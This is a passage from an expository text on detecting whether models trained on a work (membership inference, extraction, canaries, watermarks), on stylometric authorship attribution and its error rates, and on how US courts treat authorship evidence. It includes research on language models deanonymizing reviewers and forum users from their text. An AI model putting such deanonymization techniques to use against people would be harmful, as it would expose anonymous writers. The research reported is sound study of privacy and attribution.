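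With ordinary training, in which the model sees each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553. Repetition raised a small model's AUC from 0.620 to 0.744 when it saw half as many texts twice each. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the usual explanation that a large model trained on more data with fewer repetitions fits each item less closely. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between how easily they could extract a text and how well LiRA detected it, so a failed membership test doesn't cast doubt on a successful extraction.

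### Why the false positive rate is unknown

LiRA works in a laboratory because researchers can train the reference models, which an author suing a developer can't do. Zhang and colleagues argue that no membership test on an ordinary work can therefore prove that a commercial model trained on it. Proof would require knowing the test's false positive rate, which is the probability that it would flag the work if the developer had trained the model without it. Measuring that rate takes many models trained without the work, and the author has only one model, which may or may not have trained on it.

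Testing many other texts on that one model does not show how often the test would wrongly flag Holt's article. Suppose that half of all training runs without Holt's article would still give it a low loss, while every comparison article would get a high loss in every run. The false positive rate estimated from the comparison articles would be zero, but the true rate for Holt's article would be 50%.

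One proposed solution is to compare works from just before the training cutoff with works from just after it. This reduces the difference in date but excludes nearly all older works. The developer may also have collected that kind of text a year before the cutoff, in which case none of the tested works were in the training set.

Another approach is to compare a published work with its unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues challenge this with an imaginary case in which J.K. Rowling chooses her hero's name at random, picking "Harry Potter" over "Leo Osborne". A developer later trains a model on Wikipedia but not on the books. The model still assigns the published text a higher probability than a version about Leo Osborne, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter. Publishing the book changed the rest of the training data, so the unpublished version is no longer a fair comparison.

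Near-copies also cause false positives. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged items merely similar to a training item. They imagine an auditor who tells a jury that a company used certain sensitive records. The company could discredit the auditor by showing that the same test flags similar records the company never had.

These objections also apply to the more recent work on extraction. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* uses the ranking formula to set cut-offs, and it compares the training passages with later Wikipedia articles. The paper acknowledges that its guarantee is only as good as the match between the two sets of passages. For 50-token passages, a small difference in date is unlikely to matter much, because the model completed so few of the later ones.

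The risk is greater in the study's test of whole books. The researchers paired each book in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with one that the same author published after the data ended. They removed quotations from the later book, then set the cut-off for memorisation at the probability of its most likely 50-token passage. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 53.3% of *The Hunger Games*, but almost none of *Killer Instinct*. The cut-offs were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take longer than the age of the universe to appear, on average.

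Years of online discussion of *The Da Vinci Code* could make its names and phrases more probable even to a model that was not trained on the book. Passages just above the cut-off are therefore weaker evidence of training on the book than passages far above it. When the researchers raised the cut-off 100,000-fold, 55.6% of the book still passed. About 12% consisted of passages that the model would very probably reproduce verbatim within 100,000 attempts, which general discussion of the book does not explain well.

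Other researchers test whole datasets, hoping that many weak traces will together give a clear result. In *idSCD*, Gobeajă, Hodoroagă and colleagues (2026) look inside text classifiers for associations between keywords and labels that are peculiar to one dataset. Averaged over three tasks, their method beat several established tests, including LiRA, but it requires access to the model's internals, and they did not test it on generative models. Combining more items also does not correct a bad comparison. If every comparison article is slightly less probable because of its date, a test on a thousand articles will detect that difference with high confidence.

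### Random marks placed before publication

Authors can create a valid comparison set if they act before publication. Zhang and colleagues recommend adding a random string, known as a canary, where web crawlers will collect it but readers won't notice it.

Suppose that a program draws one string at random from a list of 1,001 and hides it in the code of Holt's web page. The other 1,000 remain unpublished. After a model comes out, an examiner measures its loss on all 1,001 strings, and the published one has the lowest. If the model never trained on the marked page, the draw had nothing to do with the model, so each string was equally likely to be the published one. The probability that it would rank first is

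1 / 1,001 ≈ 0.1%

For a rank in the top ten, the probability is 10/1,001, or about 1%. Calculating these probabilities requires no retraining and no assumptions about how the model works. Even if a model were strongly biased toward one of the strings, the program would have had only one chance in 1,001 of drawing that string.

The 0.1% is the probability of the result if the page was not used. The probability that the page was used also depends on the base rate. Selective reporting would also invalidate the test. If a newspaper put separate marks in 1,000 articles and none of them were used, there would be a 63% chance that at least one mark ranked first (1 − (1,000/1,001)¹⁰⁰⁰). The newspaper would therefore have to name the articles in advance or report all the results. It would also need a dated record of the list and the draw to prove that nobody chose the top-ranked string afterwards.

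Marks can also help when a work exists in multiple copies. A newspaper that gave each licensee a differently marked version could learn which one the developer had collected, provided the marks survived reposting. Ordinary extraction can't distinguish unmarked copies, because their words are the same.

The main weakness is that the calculation covers only false positives. A model trained on a string once among trillions of tokens may retain no measurable trace of it, and a developer may remove hidden text before training. A mark that ranks in the middle of the list is therefore little evidence that the developer did not use the page. The method also requires outside examiners to have access to the model's probabilities, and it does not help with works already online without a mark.

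A watermark marks the whole text through its choice of words. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and a program writes or rewords the text so that it contains more green tokens than chance would produce. A model trained on enough of this text will also favour green tokens slightly, and a statistical test can detect the excess. According to Zhang and colleagues, this works with high confidence even when only 5% of the training text is watermarked. No single author's work comes close to 5% of the training data for a large commercial model, though that would be a low share for a small specialised one.

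### Training images and a model's own pictures

Membership tests may also mistake a picture that a model generated for one it was trained on. The tests look for items to which the model assigns unusually high probability, and a model also assigns high probability to its own outputs. This problem matters more as generated pictures spread online.

Zhao, Meintz and colleagues (2026), in *MGI*, tested five image generators and proposed a method for telling generated pictures from training pictures. These generators work on a compressed version of a picture, which a component called a decoder turns into pixels. A generated picture has already been through the decoder, so compressing and restoring it again changes it very little, while a photograph changes more. The method uses this difference to remove generated pictures, then applies an ordinary membership test to the rest. When one model was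 trained on another's outputs, a further step compares the two models' probabilities.

The table shows the percentage of cases each test detected with a false positive rate of 1%. The existing test is ICAS, which the new method also uses for its second step:

| Image generator | Training image or own output: existing test | Training image or own output: new method | Training image or other photograph: both |
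|---|---|---|---|
| VAR | 61.9 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| RAR | 0.0 | 99.9 | 72.5 |
| LlamaGen | 0.0 | 100.0 | 17.2 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 35.7 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 31.5 |

The new method also worked on near-copies. It separated 169 training images that RAR had memorised from the model's versions of them in 93.5% of cases, with a false positive rate of 5%. The existing tests did so in at most 3% of cases.

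The last column shows that, once the generated pictures are removed, the method is no better than the existing test at telling a training image from any other photograph. On three of the five generators, it misses most training images. The two Stable Diffusion results may be better than ordinary training would produce, because the researchers fine-tuned those models for 50,000 steps on only 2,500 photographs, so each model was trained on the same pictures many times.

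## How stylometry identifies authors and how often it errs

Texts by two people usually differ in subject, genre and date as well as in style, so stylometry can mistake these other differences for differences in style. This is also the main weakness of membership tests.

### Why small words identify writers

Early researchers looked for a single number that would identify a writer, such as average word length, average sentence length or vocabulary size. *Authorship Attribution* (Juola, 2008) reports that none proved reliable. Average word length, for example, varies too much within one author's work and too little between authors.

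Another idea was to look at choices between synonyms. Neither grammar nor meaning forces a writer to choose "big" over "large", so a consistent preference reflects habit. Mosteller and Wallace tried this on the *Federalist Papers*, 85 newspaper essays that argued for the proposed US Constitution in 1787 and 1788, but found too few synonym pairs. They turned instead to function words, such as "of", "the" and "but", which have little meaning of their own and hold sentences together.

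Writers need function words such as "but" whatever their topic, and a few pages contain hundreds of them. Few people notice how often they use each one, so these habits are hard to control deliberately. The habits differ between people because everyone learns a language from different reading and conversation. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (Mikros, 2025) describes a theory by the linguist Andrea Nini that people store frequent sequences, from parts of words to whole phrases, as chunks and produce them automatically. A writer may share any one chunk with thousands of people, but the combination can be distinctive.

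Short sequences of characters, called character n-grams, reflect many of the same habits. The sequence "ise" turns up in British spellings such as "organise". A comma, a space and a "b" often come from a comma before "but" or "because". A program can count these sequences without analysing grammar, and even a short text contains plenty of them. But their counts also depend on the topic. Dana Holt's articles about floods would contain "flo" and "ood" unusually often.

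Alexander Hamilton and James Madison both claimed 12 of the *Federalist* essays. Mosteller and Wallace compared the rates of 30 function words and combined the evidence using Bayes' rule. Suppose, with invented figures, that Hamilton used a certain word six times per essay on average and Madison used it once. If the word occurs at random, the chance that an essay lacks it is 0.25% if Hamilton wrote the essay (e⁻⁶) and 37% if Madison did (e⁻¹). The likelihood ratio for an essay without the word is therefore about 148 in Madison's favour.

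Mosteller and Wallace attributed the disputed essays to Madison, and nearly all historians agree. But the conditions were close to ideal, because there were only two candidates and both had left undisputed essays from the same years, on the same topic and for the same newspapers. Success on the *Federalist Papers* is therefore a poor guide to how well a method will work on an anonymous email.

### Burrows's Delta

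John Burrows's Delta, from 2002, compares a disputed text with any number of candidates. It starts from the most frequent words in a set of reference texts. For each word w, let μ be its average rate in those texts and σ its standard deviation, a measure of how much the rate usually varies. If f is the word's rate in text T, its standardised rate, or z-score, is

z_w(T) = (f_w(T) − μ_w) / σ_w

Delta is the average gap between the z-scores of the disputed text D and those of candidate A's known work, over n words:

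Δ(D, A) = (1/n) Σ |z_w(D) − z_w(A)|

A smaller Delta means a closer match. Suppose that an unsigned article in the *Eastmere Courier* is by either Holt or a colleague named Reeve. The table gives invented rates per 1,000 words, with z-scores in brackets:

| Word | Average | Standard deviation | Unsigned article | Holt | Reeve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 8 | 64 (0.5) | 72 (1.5) | 64 (0.5) |
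| and | 28 | 4 | 26 (−0.5) | 26 (−0.5) | 28 (0) |
| but | 5 | 1 | 6.5 (1.5) | 6 (1) | 4 (−1) |

For Holt, the gaps are 1, 0 and 0.5, so Delta is 0.5. For Reeve, they are 0, 0.5 and 2.5, so Delta is 1. Holt is the closer match.

The unstandardised rates would have pointed to Reeve, whose three gaps total 4.5 words per thousand, against 8.5 for Holt. Most of Holt's total comes from "the", whose rate varies a lot anyway. The rate of "but" usually varies by only about one word per thousand, so Reeve's gap of 2.5 is large. Mikros cites later work that attributes Delta's success mainly to how it scales the data. The pattern of words that authors use more or less than the norm distinguishes them better than the size of each deviation.

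A real comparison would use far more than three words. But because Delta is a closed-set method, it would still attribute the article to Holt or Reeve even if an intern had written it.

### Impostors, masked words and learned styles

Authorship verification has to decide whether a match is close enough. One of the best-known approaches is the impostors method, which Moshe Koppel and Yaron Winter published in 2014. It works roughly like this:

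1. Collect texts of the same kind by people who did not write the disputed text. These people are the impostors.
2. Pick a random part of the features, such as half of the letter sequences, and a random group of impostors.
3. Check whether the suspected author's known work is closer to the disputed text than any impostor's work is.
4. Repeat many times. The score is the share of rounds that the suspected author wins.

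Picking features at random guards against a match that rests on a few odd words, since many rounds will leave those words out. The choice of impostors matters just as much, because if Holt's impostors all write about football, Holt could win nearly every round on a flood story because of its topic. A score of 0.82 does not mean an 82% probability that Holt wrote the article.

LambdaG, a newer method, masks words that reveal the topic before comparing texts. In *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026) give the example of "the cow jumped over the moon", which becomes "the N V over the N", with N for noun and V for verb. The method fits one simple word-prediction model to the suspected author's masked texts and 30 more to random mixtures of other people's sentences. For each word in the disputed text, it divides the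 probability under the author's model by the probability under each of the other 30, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. The score is the sum of these averages over all words.

A style embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. The network learns which features to use, so nobody has to decide in advance whether commas or prepositions matter. Developers train it on pairs of texts, adjusting it until texts by the same author get similar lists and texts by different authors get dissimilar ones. They usually measure similarity by treating the lists as vectors and taking the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. But if each author in the training data has a favourite subject, the network can learn to distinguish authors by subject instead of style.

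### Error rates in shared tests

In a typical PAN problem, a system received one to five texts by a known author and had to decide whether that person had also written another text. Juola's *Error Treatment in Forensic Authorship Attribution* gives the results of the 2015 contest, whose documents averaged 641 words. The best system on English had an AUC of 0.811, where guessing gives 0.5. Its c@1, a form of accuracy with partial credit for leaving hard problems unanswered, was 0.757, or roughly one wrong answer in four.

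PAN has changed its task so often that its scores don't form a trend. The 2021 contest used 73,000 pairs of English fan-fiction texts, while the 2022 and 2023 contests compared texts of different types, such as writing and speech. By 2026 the contest was mostly about machine-written text. *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026) lists tasks on detecting AI text, watermarks, AI plagiarism and AI reasoning, and one on writing styles within multi-author documents.

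*AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) gives more recent figures for ordinary authorship. It tested 50 methods, mostly existing neural networks used without further training, on texts in ten languages. The best verifier had an equal error rate of 7.6%, which is the error rate at the cut-off where false positives and false negatives are equally common. When methods had to search 21,808 candidate documents for others by the same author, the best one ranked a correct match in its top five for only 25.8% of the texts.

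These results are compatible because of the number of candidates. At a 7.6% false positive rate, a verifier would accept about 1,650 wrong documents for each text.

The 7.6% is also flattering. The test counted every pair of documents by different authors, including pairs in different languages. If the test set has the same mix of languages as the whole collection, about 87% of random pairs are in two languages, and a method can reject most of those without knowing anything about style. This may explain how the best error rate for texts of at most ten tokens could be as low as 10.4%. These are the best results by length:

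| Length in tokens | Same author in the top five | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 19% | 10.4% |
| 11–100 | 22% | 7.8% |
| 101–500 | 44% | 6.0% |
| Over 500 | 54% | 4.8% |

Longer texts are clearly easier to attribute, but the collection's long texts also differ from its short ones in genre and language, so length may not explain the whole gain. The best top-five rate was 43% for Chinese and 19% for Russian. Mikros cites a better-controlled comparison in which the same people wrote on the same topics in English and Greek, and attribution was significantly more accurate in English.

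### How topic passes for style

In AuthBench, research papers were the easiest genre to attribute. The best method placed another text by the same author in its top five for 84% of research papers, compared with 12% of product reviews. But when Barlow and colleagues tested 12 existing collections, academic papers gave the weakest evidence of authorship.

Topic is the most likely explanation. The AuthBench methods read the full text, and a researcher who writes one paper on Hindi grammar will often write another. Barlow and colleagues masked the content words, which left only the formal prose that academics share. Their collection also included papers that the same person wrote years apart. If topic is the explanation, much of the 84% reflects how consistently researchers stick to a subject.

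Accuracy also depends on how similar the candidates are, so a figure for "five candidates" means little unless their similarity is known. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), two language models saw only a paper's title and abstract and had to choose its author from five people who worked on closely related topics. They were right about 40% and 42% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The task was easier when the candidates came from unrelated fields.

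### Naming an author without a list

Some language models can now name a text's author without a list of candidates. In November 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues gave models a single text, with no web access or writing samples, and asked who wrote it (*Frontier models need only one text*). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did best, correctly naming the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 peer reviews from a 2020 machine learning conference. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so the model could not have memorised the answers.

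On public texts published after its training data ended, the model named the reviewer of 78% of reviews for *Nature* journals, at least one author of 46% of new papers on language processing, and the username behind 31% of Reddit comments. The Reddit figure was 79% in a forum on the programming language C++ and 13% in one on anthropology. Longer texts seem to be easier to attribute here too. Several of the researchers and two students contributed reviews, and the model named the writer of 68% of the ordinary reviews but only 31% of the much shorter summaries that senior reviewers write.

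Accuracy depends heavily on whether the model has seen the person's other writing. Claude Opus 5.5, an earlier model, identified 92% of stories by authors it labeled as very familiar and none of the 91 by unfamiliar authors. If a model doesn't name someone, that is therefore weak evidence that they didn't write the text. Confident answers are much more informative. Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it gave a confidence of 25% or more, and only 0.3% of all its answers were both wrong and at least 80% confident.

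This kind of identification goes beyond stylometry, because a peer review also shows what the reviewer knows and which papers they think the authors should have cited. Desai and colleagues had an AI reword the texts, but this gave only partial protection because clues in the content remained.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) relied on such clues even more. They summarised the posts of 338 users of the forum Hacker News, removed names and links, and gave the summaries to a model with web search. It correctly identified 67% of the users, and 90% of the names it gave were right. All 338 had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably less careful than most anonymous users. Lermen and colleagues note that these tasks get harder with more candidates, and that guesses are less often right when the true person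 may not be among them.

### When several tests agree

Because single tests err often, analysts usually run several. Juola argues in his slides on error treatment that if one test has an error rate of 30%, two independent tests have a rate of 9% and three a rate of 2.7%. He then mentions four tests that gave similar results when he linked a pseudonymous novel to J.K. Rowling.

Suppose two independent tests each err 30% of the time on a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely beforehand. Both tests are wrong 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09), both are right 49% of the time, and otherwise they disagree. When they agree, their shared answer is therefore wrong in 9 cases out of 58, or 15.5% of the time, rather than 9%. When three such tests agree, the figure is 7.3%.

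The bigger problem is independence. Tests on characters, words and phrases overlap because phrases consist of words and words of characters. If Holt and Reeve both cover floods, all three tests may mistake one for the other. Suppose that for half of all texts, something of this kind makes every test give the same answer, which is wrong 30% of the time, and that for the other half the errors are independent:

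| Number of tests | All wrong, independent errors | Wrong when they agree, independent errors | All wrong, partly shared errors | Wrong when they agree, partly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 15.5% | 19.5% | 24.7% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.3% | 16.4% | 23.9% |

With partly shared errors, the third test adds almost nothing.

Real tests show a similar pattern. In *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese*, Ghatpande, Tsuge and colleagues (2026) combined up to five traditional tests on blog posts, counting features such as pairs of characters, function words and the characters next to commas. The best combination of two tests had an equal error rate of 12.0%. With three, four and five tests, the rates were 11.8%, 11.9% and 11.9%. The extra tests helped little partly because some were weak on their own,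 but Ghatpande and colleagues also found that the scores were correlated and warn against simply multiplying them. Combining character pairs with a neural embedding reduced the rate to 9.7%, and no larger combination got below 9.3%.

An analyst can avoid the assumption by running all the tests on texts of known authorship and counting how often they give the same wrong answer.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

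Many forensic scientists now think an expert should report a likelihood ratio instead of declaring a match. The ratio compares how probable the text's features are if the suspected author wrote it with how probable they are if someone else did. The court supplies the prior odds from the other evidence in the case.

Ghatpande and colleagues describe the ratio as similarity divided by typicality. Two articles may both put a comma before "and", but this is weak evidence that the same person wrote them if the *Courier*'s editors require it. Typicality depends on the relevant population, meaning the people who might have written the text if the suspect did not. For an unsigned *Courier* article, that would be other local reporters, not novelists or the general public.

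Calibration turns a raw score into a ratio. The analyst collects pairs of texts from the relevant population, some by one author and some by two, and scores them all. If 20% of the same-author pairs and 2% of the different-author pairs score close to the pair in the case, the ratio is 10. If Holt and nine other reporters were initially equally likely to have written the article, the odds that Holt wrote it rise from 1:9 to 10:9, a probability of about 53%.

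In practice, analysts usually fit a line instead of counting nearby scores:

log LR = α + βs

Here s is the score, and logistic regression fits α and β to the known pairs. Barlow and colleagues point out that this takes judgement as well as data. The pairs should resemble the case, but nobody has defined how closely. There may be few comparable texts for something like a threatening letter, and the opposing expert can challenge every choice.

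The standard measure of how well the ratios work is the log-likelihood-ratio cost, or Cllr:

Cllr = ½ [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-author pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-author pairs]

Zero is perfect. A system that always reports a ratio of 1, and so says nothing either way, has a Cllr of 1. The formula punishes confident mistakes heavily. Imagine a system that points the right way for 90% of pairs of each kind and always claims the same strength, for example 100 for one author and 1/100 for two:

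| Strength claimed | Cost when right | Cost when wrong | Cllr |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 6.66 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 13.29 | 1.33 |

The system is 90% accurate in every row. It is right nine times for each time it is wrong, so the strength it should report is 9. If it reports 1,000, its overconfidence cancels out all the information it provides, and if it reports 10,000, a court would do better to ignore it.

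Ghatpande and colleagues tested pairs of 1,000-character Japanese blog posts by 2,287 authors. Their best combination of tests had a Cllr of 0.325. At worst, it produced a likelihood ratio of about 65 in favour of a wrong author and one of about 250 against the right author. One correct match had a ratio of about 10²⁸, which the team calls implausibly large, even for DNA evidence. All the posts came from one blogging service and a single year, and the team expects worse performance in real cases, where an analyst may have to compare an email with social media posts.

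Barlow and colleagues tested English texts with LambdaG and logistic regression. These are some of their results for Cllr:

| Texts | Cllr |
|---|---|
| Chat logs | 0.22 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.30 |
| Blogs | 0.41 |
| Company emails (Enron) | 0.52 |
| Newspaper articles | 0.81 |
| Academic papers | 0.89 |

The newspaper figure is discouraging for a case like Holt's. More text helps a great deal, at least in some genres. Cllr was above 0.9 with only 100 tokens each of known and disputed text messages, but it was sometimes below 0.005 with several thousand tokens of emails from another company. But some tests on emails and tweets had a Cllr above 1, probably because the team had only 40 to 60 problems for calibration.

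Before calibration, LambdaG's scores greatly overstated the strength of the evidence. They are logarithms of ratios, and the largest, about 3,322, corresponds to a ratio with more than a thousand digits. Barlow and colleagues suspect that the cause is the same error as in multiplying test results. LambdaG adds up the evidence from every word as if the words were independent, but a writer's tenth "however" is much less informative than the first. They therefore tried multiplying the score by the share of words that occur only once in the disputed text. This method needs no calibration pairs and did better than logistic regression in about 45% of tests.

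### Known authors but no removal experiments

Researchers can measure stylometry's error rates because most published texts carry a byline. Editors and ghostwriters make some bylines unreliable, but researchers can still collect thousands of pairs with known answers. In training data attribution, the true source is known only in special cases, such as the invented encyclopedia articles that Li and colleagues planted. Attribution researchers have shared benchmarks, including DATE-LM, but no blind contest as long-running as PAN.

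Researchers who trace model outputs to training documents also rarely calibrate their scores. An influence score of 3.2 has no agreed meaning as evidence. A developer could calibrate the scores by planting documents before training, scoring them alongside documents that could not have been the source, and converting the results to likelihood ratios, as stylometrists do. The relevant population would matter here too, because ratios from planted encyclopedia articles that each appear once might be badly wrong for a news story reposted forty times.

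Stylometry has no equivalent of retraining a model without a source. If Holt's prose resembles Reeve's, a style comparison cannot determine whether Holt learned from Reeve, Reeve from Holt, or both from the same editor.

A method with good average results may still be unsuited to a particular dispute. In *The Idea of Progress in Forensic Authorship Analysis*, Grant (2022) therefore proposes that forensic linguists validate their procedure for each type of case question, rather than validate a system in general. For tracing a model's output to its training data, this would mean measuring how often an influence method identifies the wrong news article as the source of a chatbot's paragraph, since its score on small photographs is a poor guide to that error rate.

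## Authorship evidence in court and in public investigations

In the United States, a judge decides whether authorship evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. The rules for this decision cover all expert witnesses, so they would also apply to one who testified that a chatbot's paragraph came from a particular article.

### What the law asks of an expert

*Frye v. United States* (1923) admitted scientific evidence only if scientists in the field generally accepted the method. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made general acceptance one of five considerations for federal courts. Selznick, in *Forensic Linguistics*, a 2024 survey of authorship and voice evidence, lists them:

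1. Can anyone test the method, and has anyone done so?
2. Has it been through peer review and publication?
3. What is its known or potential error rate?
4. Do any standards control how experts use it?
5. Does the relevant scientific community widely accept it?

*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) required judges to screen experts who rely on technical skill or experience, as well as scientific experts. It also made the list of questions flexible, because some of them make little sense outside science. For example, nobody expects a property valuer to publish a valuation method for other valuers to criticise. A few states, including Illinois and New York, still follow *Frye*.

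Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an expert's method must be reliable in general, and the expert must have applied it reliably to the facts of the case (National Academies, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, 2025). The rules committee amended the rule in December 2023 because it was concerned about the quality of federal rulings on forensic evidence, according to *Judging Firearms Evidence*. The rule now makes clear that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony probably meets the requirements.

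*Who Wrote This?* (Ainsworth and Juola, 2019) uses an example from the law professor Lawrence Solan, with two imaginary experts, to explain why the error rate matters. Lucy uses a computer method that gave the right answer in 88% of tests. Lacy, a trained linguist, relies on 36 features of style and has never tested them on texts whose authors she could check. If Lucy's accuracy is the same for matching and non-matching texts, a match from her has a likelihood ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7. Lacy may be more accurate than Lucy or much less so, but jurors have only Lacy's confidence to go on, so they cannot weigh her evidence against the rest of the case.

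### The Van Wyk ruling

Federal prosecutors in New Jersey charged Roy Van Wyk with making threatening communications between 1993 and 1998. They wanted James Fitzgerald, an FBI agent who had worked on the Unabomber case, to testify that Van Wyk had written a set of anonymous letters. Fitzgerald had read 22 letters to become familiar with them, then colour-coded their punctuation and spelling, threats, interesting phrases and commonly confused words such as "there" and "their". In some anonymous letters, the writer left out apostrophes or put a comma or quotation mark in their place. Two other law enforcement officers reviewed the results, but nobody outside the FBI did.

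Bassler (2000), in *United States v. Van Wyk*, accepted that Fitzgerald had enough experience to testify as an expert, but limited the testimony:

| Proposed testimony | Ruling |
|---|---|
| Similarities between Van Wyk's known writings and the anonymous letters | Allowed |
| Fitzgerald's opinion that one person wrote all the anonymous letters, and that this person was Van Wyk | Barred |
| Evidence from outside the writings, such as Van Wyk's history and facts about the women who received them | Barred |

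Judge Bassler barred Fitzgerald's opinion on authorship because neither Fitzgerald nor the prosecution could give an error rate, say how many writing samples an expert needs, or point to any meaningful peer review. Several courts had already limited handwriting experts in the same way, letting them describe similarities but not name the writer. Bassler also worried that jurors would give the opinion more weight than the method deserved because it came from an FBI agent.

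The outside evidence had a different fault, because Fitzgerald was in effect using Van Wyk's role as the aggressor to show that he was the author, when authorship was meant to help the jury decide whether he was the aggressor. Bassler called this disguised evidence of bad character. The jury had already heard the underlying facts and would have counted them twice if an expert had repeated them as part of a finding about style.

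Bassler thought the comparison of features was more useful because an experienced reader could point out patterns that jurors might miss. But the ruling also let Fitzgerald tell the jury how often he had seen a given habit before. A likelihood ratio depends on this kind of judgement of typicality, and Fitzgerald had used no statistics. Jurors who hear that two sets of letters share several rare habits will probably conclude that one person wrote both. They would then reach the conclusion that the judge had excluded, based on claims of rarity that nobody had tested either.

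### How later courts have ruled

Selznick found eleven later reported decisions on authorship or voice identification. Nine involved authorship. (The article says eight, but its own list has nine.) Two of those nine courts rejected the evidence for reasons unrelated to linguistics, and in a third the expert gave only a written declaration. These are the other six:

| Case | Type of analysis | What the court allowed |
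|---|---|---|
| *McGuire* (New Jersey, 2011) | Stylistic for the prosecution, computational for the defence | Comparison of the writings by both experts |
| *Fahlman* (California, 2012) | Stylistic | An opinion that a dead person had not written a disputed letter |
| *Coleman* (Illinois, 2014) | Stylistic | Similarities but no opinion on the author, with a second expert pointing out differences |
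| *Dutcher* (federal court, Utah, 2019) | Stylistic | Testimony without restrictions |
| *Masters* (California, 2019) | Stylistic | An opinion that a prisoner had more likely than not not written incriminating documents |
| *Kleiman* (federal court, Florida, 2020) | Stylistic | An opinion that the disputed and known documents probably had the same author |

A stylistic analyst reads the texts and judges which features matter, as Fitzgerald did, while a computational analyst counts features chosen by a fixed procedure. In *Kleiman*, the court allowed a stylistic expert to give the kind of opinion barred in *Van Wyk* twenty years earlier. Better evidence of accuracy doesn't seem to explain the change, since Selznick found no studies of whether stylistic experts identify authors better than laypeople do.

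Specialists disagree about what some of these courts decided. Dundon, in *‘A Shifting Precipice of Unsettled Law’?*, traced the American case law on stylistic evidence because few recent summaries existed. Selznick disagrees with Dundon about whether *Kleiman* allowed the expert to go beyond listing similarities and differences. The published decisions are also a poor sample of expert testimony, because many experts testify without a dispute that leads to a written ruling.

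*Being Pragmatic About Forensic Linguistics* (Cheng, 2013) offers an explanation for the inconsistency. Judges often recite the *Daubert* factors without treating them as requirements. Instead they give the expert a "hard look", considering whether the expert oversells the method, can explain why it works, and responds to criticism. Carole Chaski, a computational linguist, reported that she testified in a state that required general acceptance after she had repeatedly said her method was experimental. Because a careful, candid expert can pass this review with a method of unknown accuracy, an earlier court's decision to admit a method is weak evidence that it works.

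### Should experience and algorithms face the same test?

Selznick proposes that courts require computational analysis to satisfy the five *Daubert* factors and treat stylistic analysis as "other specialized knowledge" under *Kumho Tire*. For stylistic analysis, the judge would ask about the expert's training, the care taken, whether anyone outside the field relies on the method, and whether the expert considered other explanations for the similarities.

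The case for stylistic experts is strongest when there is little text. A ransom note may have too few words for a computer to count usefully, but a linguist may recognise one informative phrase. One kidnapper asked for the money to be left on the "devil strip", a local name around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between pavement and road. The linguist Roger Shuy inferred that the writer came from there, and only one of the suspects did. McMenamin (2004) writes in *Disputed authorship in US Law* that trial courts have admitted a substantial body of such testimony and that appeal courts have upheld it. McMenamin is himself a stylistic analyst, and wrote the only publication on the method that the prosecution cited in *Van Wyk*.

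Ainsworth and Juola want every method tested for accuracy on texts like those in the case, by an analyst who does not know the answers. They accept that an untested method may be accurate, but object that nobody can know whether it is. Texts are also unusually easy to test on because analysing a letter, unlike chemically testing a bloodstain, does not use it up. Juola has an interest in the outcome as a computational analyst, but the demand applies to algorithms too. In a 2013 test taken by eighteen teams, two did worse than guessing.

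Stylistic experts sometimes reach opposite conclusions. Grant describes *Brisco v. VFE* (1984), apparently the first American courtroom dispute over an authorship analysis. McMenamin attributed a libellous letter to Brisco, and a second linguist endorsed the method and conclusion, but two more linguists then criticised the analysis. Selznick uses a ransom note from the 1932 Lindbergh kidnapping to show how easily experts can disagree. The note has "gut" for "good" and "anyding" for "anything", which suggests a German speaker. But the writer spelled "signature" and "indication" correctly and misspelled "where" and "money", which could suggest that the writer faked the errors.

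Selznick's answers to two of the proposed questions are circular. Selznick finds no studies showing that stylistic experts do better than laypeople, and instead cites judges who thought the experts helpful. Selznick also cites courts that admitted the evidence as support for the claim that the field reaches reliable results. *Authorship Attribution under the Rules of Evidence* (2008) gives reason for caution because it finds that the methods of law enforcement specialists often lack scientific reasoning and testing.

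Whether an expert's statement needs an error rate should probably depend on the kind of statement it is, not on whether a person or a program produced it. Experience may be enough to support Shuy's reasoning about "devil strip", since jurors can look up the term in a dialect dictionary and follow the argument. A statement that two letters probably have the same author needs an error rate because jurors can't check it themselves.

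Cheng warns that numerical evidence is also risky, because jurors are used to weighing vague words like "consistent", but few jurors or lawyers can find a bad assumption in a statistical model. He proposes that courts require stylistic experts to take blind tests on texts with known authors. Analysts who adapt a model to a case would have to report its accuracy on texts they had not used to build it.

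### The rise and fall of cusum

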